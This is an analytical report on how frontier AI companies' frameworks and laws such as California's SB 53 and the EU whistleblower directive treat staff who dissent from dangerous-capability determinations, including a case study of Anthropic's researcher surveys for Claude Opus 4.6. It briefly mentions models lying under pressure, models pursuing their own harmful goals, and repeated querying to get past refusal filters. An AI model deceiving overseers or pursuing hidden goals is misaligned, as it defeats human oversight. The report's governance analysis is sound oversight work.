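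They could also intervene earlier, because Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels. These can draw on expert assessments as well as test scores. When a model reaches one, the company examines how close it is to the critical level, involving internal and external experts "as needed". This would be a good time for the three to explain why a patient novice could get more out of the model than the tests suggest. If the company still concludes that the model is far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold. That could be reasonable if the model reached the old threshold because the tests had become too easy, but the next model might then get less scrutiny.

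Staff can also disagree about whether to test a model at all. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, but reassesses a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the improvement could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. A biologist who thinks a small update has made the model much better at laboratory work would have to persuade the company that the update meets both conditions before there were new biology results to discuss.

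Amazon's reporting duty covers "any evaluation" that exceeds the threshold, while the company expects to need several evaluations to determine whether a model has reached it. If a study with human participants found that the model gave dangerous help and the automated tests did not, the team would arguably have to report the study even if most members thought the model fell short of the threshold. But the threshold's wording makes the three's case harder, because it requires help that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. The nine could point to the model's erratic troubleshooting and argue that its help is unreliable. The three would have to reply that a person who keeps asking can still get reliable help from an unreliable model.

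Microsoft and Meta avoid much of this problem. Microsoft's executives receive the documentation for the deeper assessment and make the deployment decision, apparently even if the model's initial risk is low or medium. This doesn't apply to models that show no early signs of advanced ability on general benchmarks, because they never reach the deeper assessment. At Meta, the two senior officials decide the risk level themselves, so they can settle the dispute between the nine and the three, but only if someone tells them about it.

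The dispute would also have higher stakes at Microsoft. The company rates a model "High" if it meaningfully helps someone with, for example, a general science or engineering education make and deliver a known biological or chemical weapon. The rating rises to "Critical" if the model significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. If the three are right about novices, they may be arguing for the highest rating. Microsoft would then have to reduce the risk to medium or low before release, or pause development and deployment if it could not.

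### Where staff can take an objection

Microsoft encourages all employees to report "concerns relating to this framework and its implementation", as well as broader concerns about its AI governance. This covers a missed test, a judgement that staff think is wrong, and a threshold they think is badly written. OpenAI's framework also refers to its "implementation", but Microsoft's wording more clearly covers objections to the framework itself, such as a biologist's concern that a threshold ignores an important kind of attacker.

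Microsoft sends these concerns to its existing reporting channels, which include an anonymous option, and promises employees who raise them protection from retaliation. The three reviewers could therefore file their objection the morning after the decision. What would happen next is much less clear, because the framework sets no deadline, doesn't require a reply and has no rule for sending a concern to the executives who approved the model.

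Microsoft's general reporting channels are mainly for misconduct. On its public reporting page, the company lists an online portal, a telephone line and the address of its Business & Regulatory Investigations team, and suggests that people can also talk to a manager, human resources, finance or the legal department. It allows anonymous reports through an external hotline where local law permits. An investigator on the investigations team would know how to handle a report of bribery, but would have more difficulty with a report that nine biologists had underestimated a language model, and might well send that report back to the biology team.

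In 2025, Microsoft added a category called "Trusted Technology Review" to the portal. According to Neowin's *Microsoft now lets employees raise concerns anonymously*, the category covers practices that employees believe "may violate the company's policies" on developing and deploying technology. The full message, which GeekWire obtained, shows that the change followed an investigation into reports that customers had used Microsoft's cloud service to store data from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The category would suit an employee who knew that evaluators had skipped a required test. The three know of no violation, so they would have to rely on the framework's broader invitation and hope that whoever received their report had read the framework.

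Protection from retaliation may similarly depend on the type of concern. Under its general policy, Microsoft can discipline or dismiss anyone who retaliates against a person for raising "a compliance concern", which may not include a scientific disagreement. The framework does not limit its protection to compliance concerns, so it gives the three better grounds for complaint than the general policy does.

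Meta's planned protocol would cover the three reviewers' objection more explicitly than Microsoft's channels do. In April 2026, Meta was developing a way for staff to report noncompliance with its framework and also "any specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from catastrophic risk. Staff could report such a danger even if no rule had been broken. The three could argue that releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen poses such a danger, although the nine would dispute that it is either specific or substantial.

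Meta also promised to regularly update the person who made a report on its status and any steps taken to resolve the issue. Anthropic's RSP and OpenAI's rules on safety concerns include no such promise. People could report confidentially and, if they chose, anonymously. Meta already had a general whistleblower and complaint policy that staff could use while they waited for the new channel.

Under Meta's plan, every report would ultimately go to its internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Objections would therefore reach people who can reverse the decision, which is not true of many channels. But two of the three recipients are the officials who made the decision, and Meta offers no alternative for reports about them. Anthropic's rules, by comparison, require that staff have an option outside the RSO's reporting line.

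The other problem is that Meta's promise against retaliation may not cover everything staff can report. It covers employees who report noncompliance in good faith or refuse to take part in unlawful conduct, but does not mention those who report a danger that involves neither. Meta may have intended to protect them too, and the law may do so anyway, but the published wording does not clearly protect them when they use the channel.

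### What xAI removed

In its December 2025 framework, xAI allowed employees to "anonymously report concerns about nonadherence, with protections from retaliation". It also said employees had "whistleblower protections" if they went to government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". The June 2026 version contains neither statement, nor any equivalent.

The June text mentions staff only in a list of ways to identify critical incidents and imminent threats, which includes "employee escalation", automated monitoring and public comments on X. It also lists anonymous reporting channels, user feedback and checks of public forums as possible ways to monitor a model after release. An employee might be able to use such a channel, but xAI does not promise to protect employees who do.

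xAI did not explain the change in the new framework. The June version follows the European code of practice closely and has a different structure, so the drafters may have moved the promises to an internal policy or simply left them out when they reorganised the document. Employees also keep whatever legal protection they had, because the sentence about government agencies seems to describe existing rights and not to create new ones. The timing was unfortunate, however. Less than three weeks earlier, Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) had reported on a lawsuit whose allegations no court had yet tested.

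The three reviewers lost less from xAI's revision than an engineer who knew that the company had skipped a required safeguard would have. The anonymous channel was for reports that xAI had failed to follow its framework, so it would have covered the engineer's report but not the reviewers' dissent. The sentence about agencies referred to imminent threats, and a biologist worried about what a novice might do over several months would have trouble calling that imminent.

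That engineer also lost two clear rules to enforce, because the June framework omits numerical limits that xAI had set in December. xAI had said it would deploy a model only if it answered less than 5% of restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. It also required a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure. Under those rules, an employee who found that a released model had answered 8% of the restricted questions could have reported a violation without arguing about anyone's judgement.

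The limit on restricted questions would not have settled the three reviewers' dispute, because it measured how often a model answered, not how useful the answer was to a novice. A model that met the limit could also still answer someone who kept asking. If a model has an independent 5% chance of answering a restricted question each time, a person who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). The real chance is probably lower, since a filter that blocks a question once will tend to block it again. But a reviewer could reasonably have asked xAI to test repeated attempts before relying on the average.

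### Silence at Google DeepMind and Amazon

In the governance paragraph of its framework, Google DeepMind refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight". This could equally mean that an individual scientist can take a disagreement to someone more senior or that only the heads of those reviews can start an escalation. Google DeepMind does not mention anonymity, retaliation or disagreement anywhere in the framework, so staff would have to ask colleagues what the procedures allow.

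Amazon's language sounds more promising, but it appears in an appendix about security, surrounded by text on background checks, access controls and data centres. The appendix describes a culture in which employees follow principles such as "when in doubt, escalate" and "no blame". If these principles applied to model evaluations, the three would have a strong case for taking their doubts to senior leadership. As written, an engineer who found an unprotected copy of a model could cite "when in doubt, escalate", but a biologist who thought an evaluation was too easy would be stretching its meaning.

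Amazon also includes the framework in its Responsible AI Governance Program, which is supposed to make adherence visible across the company. This could help someone notice that a team had skipped a step. The program does not give the three a person to approach, so they would probably start with their manager, who may report to the senior vice president responsible for the launch.

### Could the three claim that someone broke a rule?

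Several of these companies promise to test for the most a model can do, so the three reviewers might be able to present their objection as a report of noncompliance. Amazon runs "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer bounds of a model's abilities. Meta commits to capturing the upper bound of risk and to testing the model with the supporting software available in the proposed deployment. Microsoft wants evaluators to account for the resources a realistic attacker would have.

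If the evaluators accepted only the model's first answer to each question, the three could argue that the evaluation had not found the outer bound of the model's abilities, and an investigator could check this by reading the test records. Their claim would be weaker under the current version of Anthropic's RSP, in which Anthropic promises significant effort but does not describe what evaluators must do.

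The claim would fail if the evaluators had let the model try several times and the nine had concluded that a novice could not tell a good answer from a bad one. The company would then have followed its rules, and the dispute would again be about judgement. Amazon staff can base this argument on their company's framework, but that framework includes no channel for raising it.

### What goes on the record

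None of these companies commits to recording how many specialists disagreed with a determination or why. Microsoft comes closest by requiring its evaluators to document each capability evaluation in the deeper assessment, including the assumptions behind the method and "any concerns about the effectiveness or validity of the evaluation".

The three could use this requirement before they lost the argument. They might write that the evaluation assumed a novice would give up after a wrong answer, and that nobody had tested the assumption. Because the executives receive documentation of the capability assessments, the concern could reach them without anyone having to file a report or accuse a colleague of misconduct. But Microsoft does not specify who writes the statement, so one of the nine might draft it.

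The requirement also covers only the evaluation itself. Someone who thought the tests were sound but the conclusion was wrong would have nothing to add to the statement. Neither would someone who disputed the benefits claimed in the recommendation, for example because she thought the company had exaggerated what customers would gain from an early release.

Meta has a comparable rule. It publishes a preparedness report for each frontier release and commits to disclosing "any known issues" that could make it hard to apply the test results to real-world risks. The report must also describe the internal governance processes that recommended the model for deployment. If Meta accepted that its tests understated what a patient novice could do, it would have to tell the public. But the nine do not accept this, and Meta could reasonably think that a disputed objection is not a known issue. It could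 also describe its governance processes in full without revealing that the specialists disagreed.

Meta must update the report promptly if a change in circumstances materially alters the risk assessment. If users found ways to get better laboratory advice out of the model after its release, the three could cite this as new evidence and ask for a correction. Google DeepMind has a similar process for models that have reached one of its thresholds, and sends material changes in their safety cases back to the governance function. In the example, its model has officially reached no threshold, so there may be no safety case to change.

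### The board and the public

The frameworks contain little about company boards. Microsoft's framework is subject to board oversight and independent internal audit. Meta's directors oversee its product and regulatory compliance. Google DeepMind assesses at least once a year whether it has followed its framework, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review that assessment along with the framework when it changes. Amazon and xAI do not mention their boards. None of the five companies commits to sending staff objections to directors, whereas Anthropic commits to sending its directors the internal feedback on its Risk Reports.

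Most of these boards also supervise much besides AI. Amazon's directors are responsible for shops, warehouses and a cloud business, and Google DeepMind is one part of a much larger company. The boards may have risk committees that study AI closely, but a disagreement among twelve biologists is unlikely to reach them unless a rule requires it or a determined executive raises it.

These companies also don't require directors to approve arguments based on rivals' models, whereas Anthropic sometimes does. Google DeepMind may consider whether another company's equally capable model has weaker protections, in which case its own release would probably add little danger. Microsoft compares the help a model gives with what people can already get from existing tools, including freely downloadable models. The three reviewers at Google DeepMind could convince everyone that their model had crossed the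 threshold, and the company could still release it because a competitor had already released a model that crossed it. No published rule would require a director to agree.

Outsiders would probably not learn of the objection at any of the five companies. Microsoft commits to publishing a model's risk classification and information about the relevant evaluations, and Amazon commits to publishing information about its safety evaluation when it launches a frontier model. Both could do so without mentioning the objection. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model past a critical threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but in the example it has concluded that the model is not past the threshold.

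xAI once considered publishing something closer to what the three would want. In the December framework, its list of information that it "may publish" included a survey of employees' views on important developments in AI, such as gains in capability. A survey of that kind could have shown that a quarter of the biology specialists expected a model to be more dangerous than the official assessment suggested, without identifying any of them. The June version does not include it.

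## What the law requires of internal reporting channels

xAI dropped its promise of an anonymous reporting channel in June 2026, but California law still requires the company to have one. The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Its employee provisions all took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

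California's SB 53 bans retaliation by every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as "large" and must also run an anonymous reporting channel.

Suppose the three reviewers work in San Francisco for a large frontier developer.

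### Are the three covered?

SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk. One such risk is that a model will give expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Testing models for this ability is part of the three employees' job, so they almost certainly qualify.

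SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover many of the three reviewers' colleagues. An engineer who works on the chat interface might read a summary of the biology results and share the reviewers' worry, but assessing that risk is not her job. She can still use California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. That law protects reports of legal violations, whereas the reviewers may be able to report a danger even if no law has been broken.

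Amendments to the bill removed protection for contractors and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. If one of the three were an outside biologist the company had hired for the evaluation, she would be doing the same work as the other two without the same protection.

### Can they report their dissent?

A covered employee can report either that the company's work has created a "specific and substantial danger" to the public by giving rise to a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act.

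The first does not require that a rule was broken, so it could cover dissent. The three do not have to be right, because the Act protects them if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information reveals such a danger. The company would surely point out that nine specialists disagreed, but competent biologists can read the same results differently, so being in the minority does not make their belief unreasonable.

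It would probably not be enough for the three to argue in a memorandum only that the model has crossed the company's threshold. A model can cross a threshold and still pose little danger, which is roughly what METR concluded about Anthropic's models and automated research. The three would have to explain how the release could lead to mass casualties. The determination they dispute helps them make that case, because it is the company's reason for releasing the model without stronger safeguards.

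They would also have to show that the model gives "expert-level assistance". The Act does not define this phrase, so the dispute about the model's erratic answers would resume, this time over whether such help counts as expert.

The Act specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. Suppose the three think that releasing the model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. That averages ten deaths a year (0.001 × 10,000), although in almost every year nobody would die. One judge might call this danger substantial because so many people could die, and another might call it remote. No court appears to have decided the question.

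The Act excludes a risk that comes from information people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", the Act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. So the company could not use this exclusion by arguing that a rival's model already gives the same help. It could still argue that its own model would not materially contribute to an attack.

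A careful memorandum from the three would probably meet the standard. A reviewer who only thought the threshold should also cover trained biologists would have a harder time meeting it, unless she could link the gap to a danger from a particular model.

The second ground, a violation of the Act, matters more for noncompliance reports. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the Act, and California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. An employee who reports that evaluators skipped a required test may therefore be reporting a breach of the law, depending on which document requires the test. Anthropic's framework for complying with the Act is separate from its RSP, so a breach of the RSP may not violate the Act.

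If the company followed its framework, the three reviewers' disagreement with the result does not mean it committed a violation. The reviewers might have a claim if the company misdescribed their disagreement, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A system card would be false if it claimed that all the company's biologists thought the model fell short, but accurate if it reported only that "the company concluded" this. The Act also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the support of nine specialists would be a good defence.

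### What the company must do with a report

The three can take their concern to someone with authority over them, another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem, the Attorney General or a federal authority. The developer may not retaliate, and *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that it also may not use a contract or internal rule to stop them. A nondisclosure agreement therefore cannot prevent them from giving the test results to the Attorney General. Journalists and independent researchers are not on the list, so these provisions would not protect the kind of contact with outside safety organisations that Mikita Balesni says OpenAI held against him.

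If the three use the anonymous internal channel, the company must update them every month on its investigation and any action it has taken, so it needs a way to reply to them without knowing their names. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

This could help the three a good deal at OpenAI, where the written policy lets the Compliance team decide whether to escalate a safety concern to the board's safety committee. If their report qualifies under SB 53, the directors must receive it whatever Compliance thinks, though they might not receive it until three months after the release. The Act also does not specify whether "shared" means the whole memorandum or a line in a summary.

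The company must update the three, and the Act assumes that it will investigate, but it has no deadline for finishing and does not have to explain why it rejected their argument. It might send the same message every month, saying that the review was continuing. A court might decide that such a process did not meet the Act's requirement to be "reasonable". But the $1 million penalty is for listed breaches, such as publishing a false statement or failing to follow the framework, and neglecting the internal channel is not one of them.

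SB 53 lets staff use the internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but its ban on retaliation protects them only if they also have reasonable cause for that belief. An employee could therefore report a sincere concern, but if her reasons were weak, the law would not protect her.

The remedies are the strongest part of the law. Suppose one of the three sits on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership declines to renew her term after she files a report. If she sues and a court considers this retaliation, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have made the same decision anyway. A stated wish for fresh perspectives might not be enough. She can ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and the court must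 consider whether the company's conduct would make her colleagues afraid to speak up. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

Developers must also tell staff about these rights, either by displaying a notice in the workplace or by sending one to each covered employee every year and having them acknowledge it. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it for requiring this notice and for protecting internal reports.

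The public will learn only a little about what employees report. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed. This will not cover reports that stay inside a company.

It is unclear how far a California employment law protects staff outside the state. This matters most for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

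### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can choose another way. The Act's rules for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

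The Code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models. The European Commission (2025) publishes the Code with a list of signatories. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

Signatories promise in Measure 8.3 to promote a healthy "risk culture". One example in the text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk". No other rule in this section comes as close to mentioning dissent. The three would be challenging such a decision, and they would not have to claim that anyone had broken a rule or that a catastrophe was likely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the chapter as expecting companies to allow internal challenges.

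The other examples include anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. But these are examples joined by "and/or", so a signatory could leave some out. A company could also let the three challenge the decision in a meeting, then release the model without writing anything down.

The example on retaliation covers "any person" who gives information to the authorities and has reasonable grounds to believe it is true, so it could include contractors. It does not clearly cover someone whose manager punishes her for objecting in a meeting.

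Two other measures could help indirectly. A signatory can satisfy Measure 8.1 by having an executive who monitors systemic risk and is not also responsible for research or products. The three could take their objection to that person, who would have less reason to want the launch. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the EU's AI Office on request. The AI Office could therefore ask about the determination, but the company need not have recorded the vote.

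### The European whistleblower directive

The EU's whistleblower directive (2019/1937) is binding, unlike the Code. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and this protection began on 2 August 2026. Staff report through channels that each member state regulates under its own law.

The directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within about three months. Anthropic scored zero on these deadlines in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 ratings. The directive defines feedback to include the reasons for whatever the employer did or plans to do, so an employer that closes a report without acting has to give some reason. SB 53 does not require a reason.

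The directive also protects more people, including contractors and former employees. It can protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

However, the three's report would have to concern a breach, which the directive defines as conduct that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of the rules. A wrong determination is not necessarily either. They would do better to criticise the tests. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, so the three could argue that a test accepting only the model's first answer falls below that standard. This argument would fail if the test allowed repeated attempts and the nine had interpreted the results differently.

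The directive is also of limited use to people who work outside the EU, as most of these companies' safety staff presumably do. Staff would probably need to work in an EU office, such as one in Dublin or Paris, to rely on it.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter thought the existing protections had gaps. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for AI whistleblowers, with anonymous communication and clear rules on trade secrets. The Commission opened a reporting tool in November 2025. Staff can use it to report a concern, but the AI Office has no specific duty to make their employer reconsider.

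### Illinois and New York

Illinois has largely copied California's law, SB 53. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses almost the same definition of a covered employee and the same two grounds for reporting. It also requires an anonymous channel with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. SB 53 already required an anonymous process, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an improvement on California's law.

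The Illinois act is weaker in one way, because it lacks California's rules on the burden of proof, temporary orders and lawyers' fees. But the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends, protects any employee who in good faith tells a supervisor, officer or board member about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An engineer who works on the chat interface could use it without having to show that the danger was catastrophic. In this respect, an employee with no safety role has better protection for dissent in Illinois than in California.

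Developers in Illinois do not have to comply with their published frameworks until 2028, so for the first year staff there could not report a breach of the framework as a violation of the state's AI law. Annual outside audits also begin in 2028 and cover the section of the law on frameworks and publication. The employee channel is in a different section, so the auditors do not have to check whether the channel works.

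New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It contains no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Staff would have to rely on New York's general labour law, which protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to the public. That law could cover the three reviewers' objection, but it does not require a developer to set up a reporting channel, update the reviewers or tell its directors.

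### Federal measures

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of these reported commitments gives staff a way to object. A board committee might be a good recipient for the three reviewers' memorandum, but OpenAI's example shows that such a committee may not be told about a disagreement.

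The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would offer broader protection. It would cover employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The three could argue that releasing the model without stronger safeguards was such a failure, and they would not have to show that more than 50 people might be killed or injured. The bill would apply nationwide, but it concerns retaliation and would not require companies to answer reports. Congress does not appear to have passed it, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current session ends in January 2027.

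### Which of the six questions the law answers

| Question | California (SB 53) | Illinois (SB 315 and the general Whistleblower Act) | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff raise the objection? | Safety staff can, if they reasonably believe there is a catastrophic danger | Safety staff can on the same terms; others can report a substantial danger | Only if it concerns a breach of the AI Act |
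| Does anyone record it? | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | Employers must keep a record of each report |
| Does it reach someone able to reverse the decision? | Officers and directors, at least quarterly | Officers and directors, at least quarterly | An impartial person or department, not necessarily the board |
| Must anyone answer it? | Monthly updates, without a duty to give reasons | Monthly updates, without a duty to give reasons | Feedback within about three months, with grounds |
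| Does the public learn of it? | Aggregated information about reports to the Attorney General | No requirement to publish information about staff reports | No general requirement |
| Does the developer protect the objector? | Yes, with strong remedies | Yes, mainly through the general act | Yes, including contractors and former staff |

The law mainly protects the objector, and in California and Illinois it also requires that qualifying reports reach the directors. It does much less to ensure that dissent is recorded and answered. SB 53 implies some record, because a company must keep a report to share it with its directors each quarter, but that record would cover only the complaint. The chief executive reads an evaluation report before deciding, and none of these laws requires anyone to note in it that three specialists, a quarter of the group, disagreed.

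Only the EU directive requires an employer to give grounds for its response, and only to people who report a breach. The employer could give a procedural reason, such as that the evaluators had used accepted methods, without addressing whether a patient novice could get dangerous help from the model.

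## Whether published risk assessments disclose internal disagreement

Neither the frontier AI laws nor the developers' own frameworks require a company to tell the public that its specialists disagreed about a model. Anthropic chose to do so in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It had asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and five first answered that it probably could or already could. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported in its summary of the results that none of the 16 believed the model could.

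### Uncertainty, splits and dissent

In the biology example, nine of the company's twelve specialists thought the model fell short of the threshold, and three disagreed. In its system card, the company could describe the result as uncertain, report the split, or print the three reviewers' argument about patient novices with its reasons for rejecting it.

A statement of uncertainty does not reveal whether anyone disagreed. If all twelve specialists put the chance that the model has crossed the threshold at 25%, they are unsure but agree. If nine put it at 5% and three put it at 85%, the average is still 25% ((9 × 5 + 3 × 85) ÷ 12), so the company could describe the result in the same words. But in the second case three people are almost convinced, and a reader would want to know what they saw in the model's answers that the other nine did not.

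Publishing the split would alert the reader to this but wouldn't show whether the three have a good argument. The reader needs their reasons to judge that, and other people can test those reasons. For example, an outside laboratory could run a study in which novices may ask the model as many questions as they like.

### The surveys of Anthropic's researchers

Anthropic's surveys concerned a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reached if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company had previously ruled this out when models failed automated tests of short research tasks. Once models began to pass, the tests could no longer show whether a model had reached the threshold, because a junior researcher also has to manage weeks of ambiguous work and cooperate with colleagues. On one set of tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below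 0.6 would rule out the threshold, and in November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. The company surveyed its staff for more evidence.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 18 | 16 |
| How Anthropic chose them | Mainly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its coding tool | Deliberately included general research and infrastructure staff, not only heavy users |
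| Question | Could the model completely automate a junior machine learning researcher? | Was it more than 50% likely that three months of better software and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? |
| Result needed to rule out the threshold | Under half say yes, and the median estimate of the productivity boost is below threefold | None set in advance |
| First answers | Two called the model a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible |
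| Follow-up | None described | With the five who answered "likely" or "already possible" |
| Reported result | 0 of 18 thought it had crossed the threshold | 0 of 16 thought it could be such a replacement |
| Estimated productivity gain | Median 100%, mean 220% | Median 100%, mean 152% |
| Role in the determination | Supported the test results | Main basis |

The participants in the first survey, who knew Opus 4.5 well, spent more than two hours trying it on their own research tasks, taking notes and keeping transcripts. However, Anthropic did not describe the "meaningful caveats" that kept the two most impressed participants from answering yes.

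The pass mark also seems too lenient for a safety test. Anthropic could have concluded that the model was below the threshold even if eight of the 18 respondents had said it could do a junior researcher's whole job, as long as the productivity estimates were low enough. If eight well-informed people think a model can do the job, it probably can in at least some kinds of research.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic widened the sample because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, though it acknowledged that people with little experience of a model cannot judge it well. It also changed the question from what the model could do now to what it might do in three months with better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Because both the sample and the question changed, the two surveys cannot show whether opinion inside the company changed.

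### How five answers became none

Anthropic had some reason to doubt the five answers, because several of the respondents had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with these. For example, some thought the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help, and some reported very small productivity gains from using it. Anthropic contacted all five and found that each had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or took a more pessimistic view on reflection.

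The question was easy to misread because respondents had to combine a forecast of better tools, a three-month deadline, a probability and a particular grade of researcher. Anthropic did not report how many of the five misread it, which would make their original answers invalid, and how many gave a valid answer and then changed their minds.

The follow-up could also lower the count but not raise it. Anthropic described contacting the five, but not the 11 who thought replacement was unlikely. If any of the 11 had imagined a harder threshold than the real one, the follow-up would not have revealed the mistake.

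The follow-up also means that whoever ran the survey knew who the five were. Nothing suggests that anyone pressed them to change their answers. But an employee who learns that the company finds her answer surprising, a position similar to that of the three biology reviewers, may become more pessimistic for reasons that have little to do with the model.

Under the standard it had used for Opus 4.5, Anthropic could have reported the original answers and reached the same determination. Five of 16 is 31%, which is below half, and a median gain of 100% is a twofold boost, which is below threefold. The follow-up was therefore probably not an attempt to secure that determination. But "0 of 16" still suggests a unanimity that appeared only after Anthropic had gone back to the people who disagreed.

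Even if it were undisputed that none of the 16 people said yes, that would be weak evidence about the whole staff. If Anthropic had picked them at random, as many as 17% of its researchers could still have held that view, at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/16)).

Outsiders can make these criticisms only because Anthropic published the original split and explained how it arrived at zero, though those details appear more than 180 pages into the system card. The summary near the front reports that no participant thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given current or near-future tools. It adds that some respondents felt Opus 4.6 might already be close with "sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tooling". The two statements are compatible, but a reader of the summary would not know that nearly a third of the group had first given the opposite answer.

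### Why the threshold became harder to rule out

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests, so they no longer helped rule out that it had reached the threshold. One test required the model to speed up a small, heavily used piece of code. Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert 40 hours. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 made the code 427 times faster, more than twice the speedup it achieved with Anthropic's standard scaffold. The result suggested that existing tools were limiting the model's performance, which made the survey's question about better tools more important and harder to answer.

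On 10 February, Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In the system card, it called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" where the distance to the threshold was unclear. It also thought it highly probable that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

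In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model under its existing protections but was alarmed that the company had relied on an employee survey to make it. He thought the system for making such decisions had broken down, though he added that every other company's system was worse. His criticism of the process seems right. Staff are a reasonable source of evidence about research work because they do it every day, but they also work for the company that wants to release the model.

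The determination mattered less because Anthropic took the main precaution anyway. For a model past AI R&D-4, the RSP required a level of security that Anthropic already applied to Opus 4.6. It also required a written case that the company had reduced the risk from a model pursuing its own harmful goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already committed to writing reports that met this standard for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on close calls about the threshold.

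This is a sensible way to handle a disagreement, because the company could act as if the five might be right without first deciding that they were. If it had done the same in biology, it could have concluded that the model fell below the threshold and still applied the stronger safeguards, which would have given the three reviewers most of what they wanted. For Opus 4.6, however, Anthropic published the report shortly after releasing the model, so customers could use it before outsiders could check the argument.

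### What reached the Risk Report

Later in February, Anthropic published its first Risk Report under version 3.0 of the RSP. In the report's executive summary, Anthropic described the same model as "far from being able to fully automate" research and development in key fields and rated the risk "very low".

This is consistent with the system card, because version 3.0 had introduced a different threshold. Besides testing whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, Anthropic now asks whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model could replace a junior researcher well before it could replace everyone, so Opus 4.6 could have been close to the old threshold and far from the new one.

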